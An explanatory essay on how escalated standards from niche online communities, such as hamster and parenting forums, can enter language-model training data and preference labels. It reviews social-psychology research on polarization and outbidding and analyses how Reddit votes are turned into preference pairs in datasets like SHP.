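# Escalated norms from niche online communities in AI value and preference training data

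## Community norms and how models learn from human judgments

A beginner asks a pet forum whether a cage is large enough for a hamster. The strictest reply gets the most votes, and the exchange later becomes part of the data used to train a language model to answer questions. The model might then hold every hamster owner to that forum's standard, including the many who never joined a forum and would find it excessive. Many hobby and caregiving communities produce similar text and votes.

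Something close to the first half of the story happened to a new owner on Mumsnet, a British forum for parents. In *Pet hamster owning*, Fransons (2024) described ordering an 85 cm long enclosure for a dwarf hamster, the largest that would fit in the room, and then finding that it was "absolutely frowned upon" in a hamster group because it was 15 cm too short. The parents on Mumsnet were mostly milder. One thought that keeping the animal busy probably mattered more than the extra length, though another recommended a 120 cm fish tank. Someone else admitted they were too scared to show a hamster group their own 70 cm cage.

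A norm is a shared standard of conduct that a group upholds through approval and disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Those expectations can be wrong. In one set of interviews, the landlords were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Because of this kind of misjudgment, called pluralistic ignorance, the standard visible on a forum may be stricter than what its members privately think.

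Communities also differ in how strictly they hold people to their norms. The labelling guidelines in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) describe a high-conformity subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) as one where a comment by someone who had never read other comments there would probably look out of place. A community with a narrow topic can still have fairly loose norms, and the guidelines give r/blackcats as an example.

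Norm escalation occurs when a group's standard rises because of the group's social dynamics rather than new evidence. Because the term refers to how a standard developed, a very demanding norm is not necessarily an escalated one. Contamination occurs when a community's escalated norm enters a model's default answers to people outside that community.

### Unrepresentative, escalated, mistaken

People who complain that a model is too strict about hamsters may be objecting to any of three faults in a norm. A norm is unrepresentative when it differs from the judgment of the target population, meaning the people the training data should represent. It is escalated when social dynamics have made it stricter. It is mistaken when the conduct it requires does not serve its purpose, or when the burdens of that conduct outweigh its benefits. A norm can have any one of these faults without the other two.

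*Are hamsters good pets?*, an advice page from the British veterinary charity PDSA, says there is little evidence on exactly how big a cage should be, then passes on a German veterinary association's minimum of 100 by 50 cm. A hamster group that insists on 100 cm may be repeating that advice. If so, its norm is probably unrepresentative of ordinary owners but not escalated. The Mumsnet thread also suggests the norm is unrepresentative, though a single thread can't show what most owners think. There is too little evidence either way to say whether the norm is mistaken.

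Escalation can also end in a harmless norm. Suppose the members of a group that keeps hamsters in tiny cages compete to provide larger ones, until they reach the size that vets and most owners already favoured. The standard rose for social reasons, but it is now both ordinary and correct. Conversely, a norm can be mistaken even though nearly everyone has long held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are harmful or inefficient, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, and that inefficiency alone is not enough to end a norm. A perfectly representative sample of opinion would reproduce such a norm.

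Adding judgments from ordinary owners can correct a dataset that represents only enthusiasts, but it cannot fix an error that ordinary owners share. Where the enthusiasts are right about the animals, adding those judgments would make the model's advice worse.

### What a community contributes at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages, and forum material can enter at any of them. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then went on to produce text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

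At this stage, the influence of a community's text depends on how developers select and weight their data as well as on how much the community wrote. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes ranking web pages by estimated quality within each topic. In its example curve, the bottom 40% are discarded and the top 5% are repeated seven times. A later phase, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens of selected data, of which 5.9% are multiple-choice questions that another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote from Reddit posts and their comments. A commenter's opinion could therefore become the answer marked correct. However, the developers used only academically relevant subreddits, which are quite different from hamster groups. Dolma, an earlier open corpus, included less processed Reddit text, but *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes that a 2023 change in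 Reddit's policy ended unrestricted downloading of that part.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it, still by next-token prediction, to produce those answers. A forum question and its top reply already fit this format. The content of the examples seems to matter a good deal, even when nobody chose them for their values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two public datasets intended mainly to teach models to follow instructions. They tested the models during training with 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral in stance. In Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written tasks, 67% of the relevant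 examples were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, within about the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely raised its probability of a neutral answer but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a compatible result in 2026. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models closely resembled the finished products on tests of refusals, cheating at coding tasks and ethical dilemmas. The team does not extend the claim to other model families and did not test the models on cage sizes.

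The last relevant stage is preference learning, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label for which was preferred. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score answers, then use its scores to train the language model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) divides the creation of a preference dataset into three steps: sampling a prompt, producing two candidate answers and having a judge pick one. A community can contribute to each step, since its members' questions may serve as prompts, their replies as candidates and their votes as labels.

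If both candidates demand a 100 cm cage, the label cannot show any judge's preference between strict and lenient advice, though the pair may still teach the model something about tone or length. A dataset can push a model towards strictness at this stage only if its pairs differ in strictness and judges tend to choose the stricter response.

### From pairs to scores

To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and

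P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If strict answers win 80% of their pairs against lenient ones, the gap d between the two scores satisfies 0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Then e^(−d) = 0.25, and d = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90% share would give ln 9, or about 2.20.

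Only the differences between scores are meaningful because, as Lambert explains, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A high score for a strict answer therefore shows that the particular judges who compared the answers tended to prefer it to the alternatives, not that it is good in itself.

The gap also doesn't show who those judges were. Suppose (the figures are invented) that enthusiasts prefer the strict answer 95% of the time and ordinary owners 35% of the time. If enthusiasts supply three quarters of the labels, the strict answer wins 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80% of pairs, and its advantage is the same ln 4. If ordinary owners supply three quarters instead, it wins half the pairs and its advantage falls to zero, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the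 general point that pooled comparisons from many evaluators do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model of choice and the loss function.

Training a model on these scores can widen the gap. The usual objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's starting point. At the exact optimum, the odds of a strict answer over a lenient one are the starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores. Starting from even odds with d = ln 4, a β of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, which matches the original 80% preference. A β of 0.5 gives 16 to 1, or 94%, and a β of 0.1 gives about a million to one. So the model could, in principle, choose the strict answer almost every time, even though that answer loses one comparison in five in the data.

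Real training runs can stop well short of that. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer so that the two differed sharply in values, and used them to compare algorithms. They trained a small Llama model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a separate reward model and the penalty just described. The model's stance on immigration stayed almost exactly where fine-tuning had left it, whichever answer the labels favoured. It moved further with a smaller β, as the formula would suggest. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, but when the labels favoured a different stance, it moved the model only part of the way there.

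When they replaced the artificial preference dataset with two popular ones, they report little or no change, which they attribute to the preferred and rejected answers differing mostly in style and hardly at all in values. Their numbers support a slightly weaker claim, that the effect is usually small. On climate change, training on one of these datasets with a third algorithm, SimPO, raised support by 0.27, more than the 0.15 change on immigration from fine-tuning on Alpaca. For someone who suspects a forum's influence, the fine-tuning examples therefore seem the first place to look, with the preference pairs a close second if they came from a source where strict and lenient answers actually compete.

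### The claims that contamination requires

To say that contamination has happened is to assert four things at once:

1. The community's standard rose for social reasons.
2. The training data carries the raised standard.
3. The model learns it from that data.
4. The model applies it to people outside the community.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, and the uncertainty compounds. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance. A model can still be too strict if one of the claims is false, for instance because its data over-represents a demanding group whose standard never rose. That would be a separate problem, also worth fixing.

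A strict community norm may not have become stricter over time, and evidence that it did doesn't show why. In the 2018 hobby-forum thread *Cage Minimums*, for example, a member asks whether the accepted minimum has risen from 450 to 589 square inches. The question hints that the minimum was rising but doesn't explain why.

Whether the data carries the standard depends on the particular files, and intuition can mislead. A web crawler that collected the Mumsnet thread would bring back mostly forgiving advice, with the hamster group's disapproval appearing only in Fransons's complaint about it. Votes are an uncertain guide too. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found that tentative wording lowers a Reddit post's chance of a high score, and in the Reddit data that Movva and colleagues analysed, definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 percentage points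 higher. Strict replies may well benefit from this, but so may lenient ones, since "85 cm is fine" is as definitive as "85 cm is cruel".

The fine-tuning results are the best available evidence on how models learn from human judgments, but they come from whole datasets that lean clearly to one side on broad public controversies. They don't show whether a few thousand posts about cages, in a corpus of billions of words, would change a model's advice about cages. The effect is hard to predict because the posts are a tiny share of the corpus but may be a large share of its text about cages.

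The remaining problem is that a model may apply a group's norms to people outside the group. A pretrained model that continues a hamster-forum page with a stern reply has predicted the page correctly, and that needs no fix. Later training stages can remove the context. A fine-tuning example may include the question and the stern reply but not their source, and a standard reward model scores a prompt and an answer with no input for whose approval the score reflects. Even then, a model may report a norm without applying it. Telling an owner that many enthusiasts' groups ask for 100 cm, and that the evidence for an exact figure is thin, is useful. But if the owner of an 85 cm enclosure asks a plain question without mentioning any group, and the model replies that the animal is suffering neglect, it has adopted the group's standard as its default.

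## Why a community's standards rise

A group can come to demand more of its members without anyone lying, campaigning or learning anything new about its subject. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have described several ways this might happen, but very few of them studied hobby or caregiving forums. Their evidence comes mostly from laboratories and from political arguments on Twitter. Someone would still have to check a forum's archive to see which mechanism explains a rise in its standards, and each should leave a somewhat different trace in the posts and votes.

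### Discussion among people who already agree

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme position after discussion than before it. It was first found in 1961 in Stoner's MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes the experiment. Male graduate students of industrial management read twelve dilemmas, such as whether someone with a secure job for life should move to a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of the company being sound that would make the move worthwhile. The students then agreed on an answer as a group, and afterwards each gave a private opinion again. Twelve of the thirteen groups ended up more willing to take risks than their median member had been at the start. Of the private opinions, 39% moved towards risk,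 16% moved towards caution, and 45% did not change.

Later experimenters found that discussion made people more cautious about some dilemmas, including whether to marry and whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and those that started further from the middle moved more. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to attitudes. French secondary-school students who discussed Charles de Gaulle came to like him more than they already did, and those who discussed Americans came to like them less. In an EBSCO summary of the field, the conclusion drawn from this work is that polarization is likely when the topic matters to the participants, as pets and children presumably do.

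By the same logic, a forum whose members lean towards small cages should talk itself into smaller ones. Standards should therefore rise only if the group already leans strict or something else tilts the discussion that way. Sunstein gives an example of such a tilt. In a study of juries setting punitive damages, deliberation pushed awards above the median juror's figure whenever that figure was above zero, even when it was low. Most of the law students in a follow-up agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one, which Sunstein calls rhetorical asymmetry. Animal welfare may work the same way, since "she deserves more room" is more comfortable to post than "she has enough room". That is a guess, but it would explain why care forums might drift mostly towards stricter standards.

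Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. In the persuasive-arguments account, a group that leans one way can think of more reasons for that side, so each member hears several new arguments for it and few against it. In the social-comparison account, people want to look good and assume they are already on the admirable side of average. When they discover that others have gone further, they shift their own positions to get back ahead. In one experiment that Sunstein cites, people saw each other's positions but could not talk, and this alone produced about half the usual shift. The result seems to support social comparison, though Sunstein points out that other people's positions can also be evidence about the right answer. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, *Group Polarization*, found support for both accounts, with larger effects for persuasive arguments.

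Repetition also seems to matter. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Stating a view repeatedly made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Forum regulars repeat their views in this way when they tell one beginner after another that their cage is too small.

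If persuasive arguments are responsible, new reasons should appear in an archive before the standard moves, and converts should then repeat them. The reasons may be good ones, in which case the rise could reflect better knowledge. If comparison is responsible, the standard should move after members see what others do, for instance in a thread where everyone posts photographs of their enclosures, whether or not anyone argues. If repetition is responsible, the most frequent repliers should have moved furthest, without any new reasons. The three are hard to distinguish in practice because an ordinary forum post contains both a position and an argument, and the person who wrote it has usually written it before.

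Sunstein extended the laboratory result to like-minded groups that meet repeatedly, including internet discussion groups. In one experiment he describes, some participants worked at computers in separate rooms and others sat facing each other. The experimenters stressed group membership to only some of them. Polarization was greatest among those who could not see each other and had been reminded that they belonged to a group. Members of a hamster forum meet both conditions. Polarization was lowest among people who could not see each other and thought of themselves as individuals, so anonymity alone is not the cause.

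Sunstein admits a large gap in this extension. If each discussion makes a group more extreme, monthly discussions should carry it past anything its members would originally have accepted. He calls this a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it. He also found nothing in the literature explaining when groups stop shifting. A single laboratory session can show that a shift happens, but it is little help in predicting where a forum will be after ten years.

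### Competing to be stricter

In moral outbidding, community members compete for standing by stating ever stricter positions. Scholars rarely use the phrase, but "outbidding" comes from political science. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle used it in the 1970s for politicians who court the same ethnic group by taking ever more extreme positions on its behalf. Mia Bloom and others later applied it to militant organisations that compete for public support through violence. These competitors want something countable, such as votes or recruits. Forum members compete for esteem, which is harder to observe, so the word is partly a metaphor here.

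The closest account of this escalation in moral talk comes from the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke. In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), they define grandstanding as using moral talk to get others to think well of one's moral qualities. In one form, which they call ramping up, each speaker makes a stronger claim than the last. In their example, one person proposes that a senator deserves public censure. The next thinks that anyone who cared about justice would want the senator removed from office, and a third asks about criminal charges. Tosi and Warmke argue from examples and from what is known about people's wish to impress, and they did not measure how often this happens.

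Outbidding is close to social comparison that never stops. The psychologist Roger Brown, whom Sunstein quotes, thought of virtue as differing from the average "in the right direction and to the right degree". Not everyone can be above average, and each person who moves above the average raises it for the others.

A toy model shows how little outbidding it would take. Let S be the current standard on some scale, starting at 100. Each month 10% of posters state a standard 10% above S, and everyone else repeats S. The new average is

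0.10 × 1.10S + 0.90 × S = 1.01S,

and next month everyone treats that as the current standard. After 60 months the standard is 100 × 1.01^60, or about 182. In general, if a share p of posters goes a fraction g above the standard, it grows by pg a month. Five years of modest one-upmanship by a tenth of the posters would take an 80 cm cage to about 145 cm, though 90% of the posters never tried to raise anything.

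The model assumes that nobody posts below the standard. If another 10% of posters went 10% below it, they would cancel out the outbidders and the standard would stay at 100. The model also assumes that followers see the average accurately and adopt it completely within a month, that outbidders never tire or decide the standard is high enough, and that no practical limits stop them. In practice, enclosures have to fit in people's rooms, as the owner on Mumsnet found. The model treats every post as equally influential, although votes make some far more visible than others. Any steady influence, including a steady supply of good veterinary research, produces a curve of the same shape, so 1% monthly growth in a forum's minimum would not by itself show outbidding.

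The order of replies is better evidence of whether people are outbidding each other. If they are, later replies in a thread should be stricter than earlier ones, especially where many people are watching and where posters have reputations to build. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that, in bursts of collective outrage, commenters who used their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This is consistent with outbidding, since putting your name to a condemnation makes sense if it earns you credit. However, people who choose to use their names may differ in other ways, petitions are political, and aggression is not the same as a strict standard. Forum pseudonyms also fall between real names and anonymity, since they hide the person but gain a reputation over the years.

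### Approval as a reward

People may also grow stricter because strictness gets them likes. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier Twitter study in which each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. That finding leaves open whether the reward changes what people post next.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified tweets expressing moral outrage. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as much feedback as usual, the user expressed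 about 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The analysis controlled for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets.

The effect of 2–3% a day would compound into an enormous change only if the feedback also kept rising. The effect was also smaller in people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may already have made their larger adjustments, which would mean that the daily figure understates the effect on newcomers. It is equally possible that experienced users just respond less.

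Two experiments with 120 participants each tested cause and effect. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a supposed new network, then made 30 choices between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect likes. In the first experiment, outrage always earned more likes, and people chose it more over time. On their first choice, before any likes arrived, those who had seen a mostly outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by odds of nearly five to one, while those who had seen a neutral feed leaned towards the neutral one. In the second experiment, participants with the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those.

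So members of a hobby forum can learn restraint as well as outrage from approval, depending on which replies other members reward. Outrage is also a tone, not a position on how strict the standards should be, so someone who posts that 85 cm is plenty and that the cage-size police are bullies is both outraged and lenient. Evidence that approval makes members stricter would be a strict reply that scores well above its author's usual, followed by stricter replies from that author. Users who are simply becoming more committed could produce a similar pattern, so the analysis needs to compare these replies with lenient ones that scored equally well.

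### Enforcing what one privately doubts

A standard can also gain force when hardly anyone believes in it, as Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy showed in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In one experiment, participants tasted and rated wines after seeing ratings from others that made no sense. Many went along. They then evaluated the other tasters, including a lone dissenter who had rated the wine sensibly. Participants who had conformed under pressure criticised the dissenter in public. A second experiment found the same with an academic text that was really nonsense. In a third, people who enforced a norm convinced onlookers that they sincerely held it.

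Their explanation is that someone who has conformed for the sake of appearances worries about looking insincere, and scolding a deviant is an easy way to look sincere. The scolding then adds to the pressure on the next person. The same could happen on a forum, where an owner who bought a bigger cage to avoid criticism would have a reason to criticise those who didn't. But the participants were strangers tasting wine, with no animal at stake. They also enforced a standard that the experimenters had set, so the studies bear more directly on why a doubtful norm persists than on why it rises. Outbidding would have to cause the rise, while false enforcement kept people from objecting to it.

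Misreading makes the problem worse. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they had felt when writing a message with how outraged observers judged them to be. The observers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. If the same happens on a care forum, readers may take a mildly worded "I'd go bigger" as a rebuke.

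When people privately doubt a norm, their public and private answers differ. Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments, which Sunstein reviews, show how large this gap can be. Participants answered wrongly less than 1% of the time when alone and 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group gave the same wrong answer aloud, but they made far fewer errors when they could answer privately. The case of the Mumsnet parent who was too scared to show a hamster group their 70 cm cage suggests such a gap. One parent's silence can't show how many members of that group feel the same, and posts alone may never reveal it, but an anonymous poll of the members would.

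### Smaller and smaller offences

David Levari and colleagues described a different route in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer or paid to be consistent. Similarly, as clear cases became rare, participants began to judge milder faces as threatening and milder research proposals as unethical.

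A pet forum's standards could rise because the forum has succeeded. Once nobody posts photographs of a hamster in a 40 cm box, an 85 cm enclosure becomes the worst one members see. They would scold beginners about as often as before, but over larger cages. The cleanest test is to compare the replies to beginners who described nearly identical cages in 2015 and 2025. If the later replies are harsher, the forum's standard has risen.

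Levari's participants judged alone and had nobody to impress, so the shift needs no social dynamics, which makes it a slightly awkward example of norm escalation. A forum adds social dynamics by driving out clear violations, and it may also turn one person's drifting threshold into an explicit rule for everyone else. It is uncertain how far the laboratory effect carries over to forums, because a hobbyist can look up last year's advice, whereas the participants had no written definition of blue. A forum that sets a minimum cage size in centimetres should drift less than one that condemns "inadequate" cages.

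### The effect of seeing the majority

Forum users don't always move towards a visible majority. On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. After 18 hours, the site displays the most upvoted verdict at the top of the thread. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments from before and after that moment in 4,695 threads with about four million comments. Disagreement stayed about level, when it should have fallen if people were conforming.

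Just after the 18-hour mark, newcomers to the thread gave the majority's answer slightly more often than people had just before it when the verdict concerned only the poster. They gave it slightly less often when the verdict blamed or cleared everybody in the story. A growing share of comments contained no verdict. Goglia and colleagues describe the overall result as anti-conformity, but their local analysis supports the weaker conclusion that there was no collective movement either way. Only about 1% of users returned to give another judgment after the verdict, so the comparison is mostly between early and late arrivals and doesn't show anyone changing their mind. Late arrivals may come for different reasons, and early ones could often have guessed the majority view from the top comments.

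An experiment by Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, points the other way. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas from the same subreddit and rated their confidence. Some then saw information about how the community had judged, and everyone answered again. Of those who saw no such information, 5.3% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 15.9% of those who saw how the community had split. Seeing the split also made people more likely to gain confidence, which happened in 25.9% of the answers that had room for it, compared with 8.6% without the information. The more of the community disagreed with a participant, the more likely that participant was to change their verdict or lose confidence.

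These results can both be right. People who learn privately that they are in the minority may lose confidence without posting about it, while the most confident dissenters may still comment. That would fit the growing number of comments without a verdict, although nobody has tested the link. If so, a visible majority on a care forum would make the strict side more confident and the lenient side quieter. Posts would become stricter on average, but fewer opinions would have changed than the archive suggests. Both studies concern quarrels between people, though, and judging who behaved badly at a wedding is different from setting a general standard of care.

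### Departures, hobby groups and parents

Members who find a group too strict can leave. Sunstein notes that their departure makes polarization worse, because the group loses the people who would have argued back. The group's average strictness rises even if nobody who stays changes their mind. In the forum's posts, this appears as a stricter forum overall, though each continuing member posts much as before.

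Research on hobby groups suggests that verbal abuse may drive people away. In *Why Online Consumption Communities Brutalize*, Sibai, Luedicke and de Valck (2024) followed a British forum for hard house, a fast style of dance music, for its whole 18 years to learn why abuse sometimes becomes permanent when most communities manage to calm it down. They identify three patterns, sadistic entertainment, clan warfare and popular justice. In each, insults, inequalities of power and shared beliefs that excuse the insults reinforce one another. Earlier studies they review describe members who use hostile stories about norm-breakers to force them out or bring them into line, and find that heavy abuse makes people disengage.

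The study by Sibai and colleagues is the closest thing available to a long history of a hobby forum, but it is about hostility, not standards. Either can rise without the other. They offer a plausible reason for moderate members to leave, and warn that angry enforcement is poor evidence of higher standards.

The best-known work on parents' standards concerns what the sociologist Sharon Hays called intensive mothering. In *The Cultural Contradictions of Motherhood* (1996), based largely on interviews with mothers, she described an ideal of child-rearing that centres on the child, follows expert guidance and takes a lot of time, emotion and money. In *Social Class, Gender, and Contemporary Parenting Standards in the United States* (2019), Patrick Ishizuka showed more than 3,600 American parents short descriptions of parenting and found that both working-class and middle-class parents favoured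 the intensive kind.

That finding makes it less clear that parenting forums are the source. If ordinary parents already hold a demanding ideal, a forum that repeats it may represent them fairly well, and the pressure may have come from outside the forum. Parents can also approve of a standard they lack the time or money to meet. Neither study followed one group's standard over time, so they can't show whether talking to each other online leads parents to raise it.

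### What holds a standard down

People dislike those who make them look bad, which is one check on these mechanisms. In *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* (2010), Craig Parks and Asako Stone had participants play a game in which members contributed to a shared pool and drew from it. Participants wanted to get rid of a member who gave a lot and took little, partly because that person set a standard they did not want to be held to. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin found that meat-eaters were harsher about vegetarians when they expected vegetarians to look down on them. A forum member who outdoes the others therefore risks being resented. The risk is probably smaller among enthusiasts, who may admire a vast enclosure more than they resent it, and those who do resent it can stop reading.

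Newcomers bring the outside standard in with them. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 5% of posters in the toy model each month are newcomers who still hold the original standard of 100, while 10% outbid as before and 85% follow. The average becomes

0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 1.10S + 0.85 × S = 5 + 0.96S,

which stops rising when S reaches 125. A small, steady supply of people who haven't absorbed the norm turns unlimited growth into a ceiling. It only works if newcomers say what they think before they adapt, and the participants in Brady's experiments needed just twelve tweets to pick up the local style. Beginners on care forums also tend to ask questions more than they answer them, so their views may hardly register in the replies.

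Real disagreement inside a group limits polarization more strongly. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which groups contained subgroups with opposed views. Social comparison theory predicts that the two sides should move apart, while persuasive arguments theory predicts that they should converge as each hears reasons it had not considered. They converged a great deal, and ordinary polarization was small by comparison. The effect was weaker for popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the arguments. More discussion may therefore bring little convergence in a forum that has argued about cage sizes every week for years. Even there, a single dissenter can help. In Asch's experiments, errors fell by three quarters when one other person gave the right answer.

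Splinter groups remove that disagreement from the original forum, as when the owners of smaller cages escape the pressure by setting up their own. The original group then grows stricter and the new one may well become more lenient, so the platform as a whole may be no stricter than before. Someone whose dataset includes only the older, larger forum would see only the shift toward strictness.

Moderators could in principle stop an escalation by publishing a sensible minimum and closing arguments about it. Sunstein mentions deliberations run by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which participants receive prepared material on each issue and do not systematically polarize. A balanced care guide might have a similar effect. But moderators also make rules for other reasons. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders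 of subreddits, fan wikis and independent social media servers. They found that leaders adopt rules partly to solve problems inside the group and partly to show other communities what the group stands for and that it deserves to be taken seriously. A high minimum cage size could serve the second purpose very well for a group that wants to distinguish itself from careless owners.

Written rules also tend to persist. Kiene and colleagues cite evidence that people on the five largest Wikipedias edit the rules less over time, though they still discuss them. They also note that members who dislike a rule may find it easier to join another community than to change the rule. A published figure of 100 cm can therefore keep members from demanding 120 cm, but it can also keep the standard at 100 cm long after the people who argued for it have left.

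## How forum votes become preference labels, and what the labels reward

Forum members vote to move good replies up the page and bad ones down. Anyone who wants preference pairs to train a reward model has to build them from these vote scores, which serve a different purpose. Some ways of building the pairs can make the labels favor strict answers even though the voters had no such preference.

### From a thread to a pair

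The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a well-documented case. Stanford researchers built it from Reddit posts written before 2023, and it contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. They made each pair in four steps:

1. Choose a post that asks for help or information and has a score of at least 10. (A Reddit score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes.)
2. Choose two comments that reply directly to the post, each with a score of at least 2.
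3. Keep the pair only if the later comment has the higher score.
4. Label the later comment as the preferred one.

The timing condition corrects for visibility. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so an early comment's lead is weak evidence of its quality. A later comment that outscores an earlier one presumably did so because of its content.

In an example from *SHP-2*, an enlarged version of the dataset, someone asks how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. A comment suggesting an enzyme scored 340, and one about raspberry stains on a dress scored 166. The enzyme comment arrived two seconds after the other, so the pair qualifies and the enzyme comment is labeled as preferred. That gap is too short to give either comment a real head start, but in another example, from a site for academics, the gap is more than six hours.

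Grouped by subject, the original 18 subreddits are:

| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship and explanation | askacademia, askanthropology, askhistorians, askphilosophy, askphysics, askscience, asksocialscience, explainlikeimfive | 103,036 | 26.7% |
| Professional advice | askdocs, askengineers, askhr, legaladvice | 102,725 | 26.6% |
| Cooking and baking | askbaking, askculinary | 98,014 | 25.4% |
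| Debate | changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Fiction | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Animal health | askvet | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| Cars | askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |

None of these is a forum for parents or pet keepers, and the only one about animals supplies 1% of the pairs, so SHP is an unlikely source of strict advice about hamsters. But if standards have escalated among home bakers, a quarter of the dataset could be affected. The enlarged version has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 sites on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. It includes subreddits for puppy owners, cat owners, crochet, fishing, home brewing and ultralight hiking, which are much closer to the communities of concern.

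Researchers still use this data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training on data from four SHP subreddits, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses 18,013 training pairs from r/explainlikeimfive. It is harder to know what commercial developers use. Stanford notes that Anthropic has described scraping Reddit for preferences by a different method but has not released the data.

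### Strictness the voters never chose

Every winner in SHP is the later comment. If commenters try to be stricter than one another, later comments will tend to be stricter, and strict comments will win most of the pairs even if voters don't care about strictness. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the stricter comment came later in 70 of 100 pairs, and that later comments overtake earlier ones 30% of the time regardless of content. SHP would keep 21 pairs in which the stricter comment wins and 9 in which the more lenient one does. Strict comments would then win 70% of the pairs, and a reward model trained on them would learn a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favor of strictness, even though the voters were indifferent to it.

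If commenters grew milder as a thread went on, the same rule would favour leniency. An auditor with access to the original threads can check whether commenters grew stricter or milder by counting how often the stricter comment came later across all the pairs, including those the rule discarded.

If someone tells the owner of an 85 cm cage not to worry, and members vote that reply down to zero, the minimum score keeps it out of the data, even as the rejected reply in a pair. The remaining pairs may all be between strict replies, which teach a reward model little about strictness. Heavy disapproval could therefore affect the labels less than mild disapproval, although supervised fine-tuning could still copy the strict replies left in the data.

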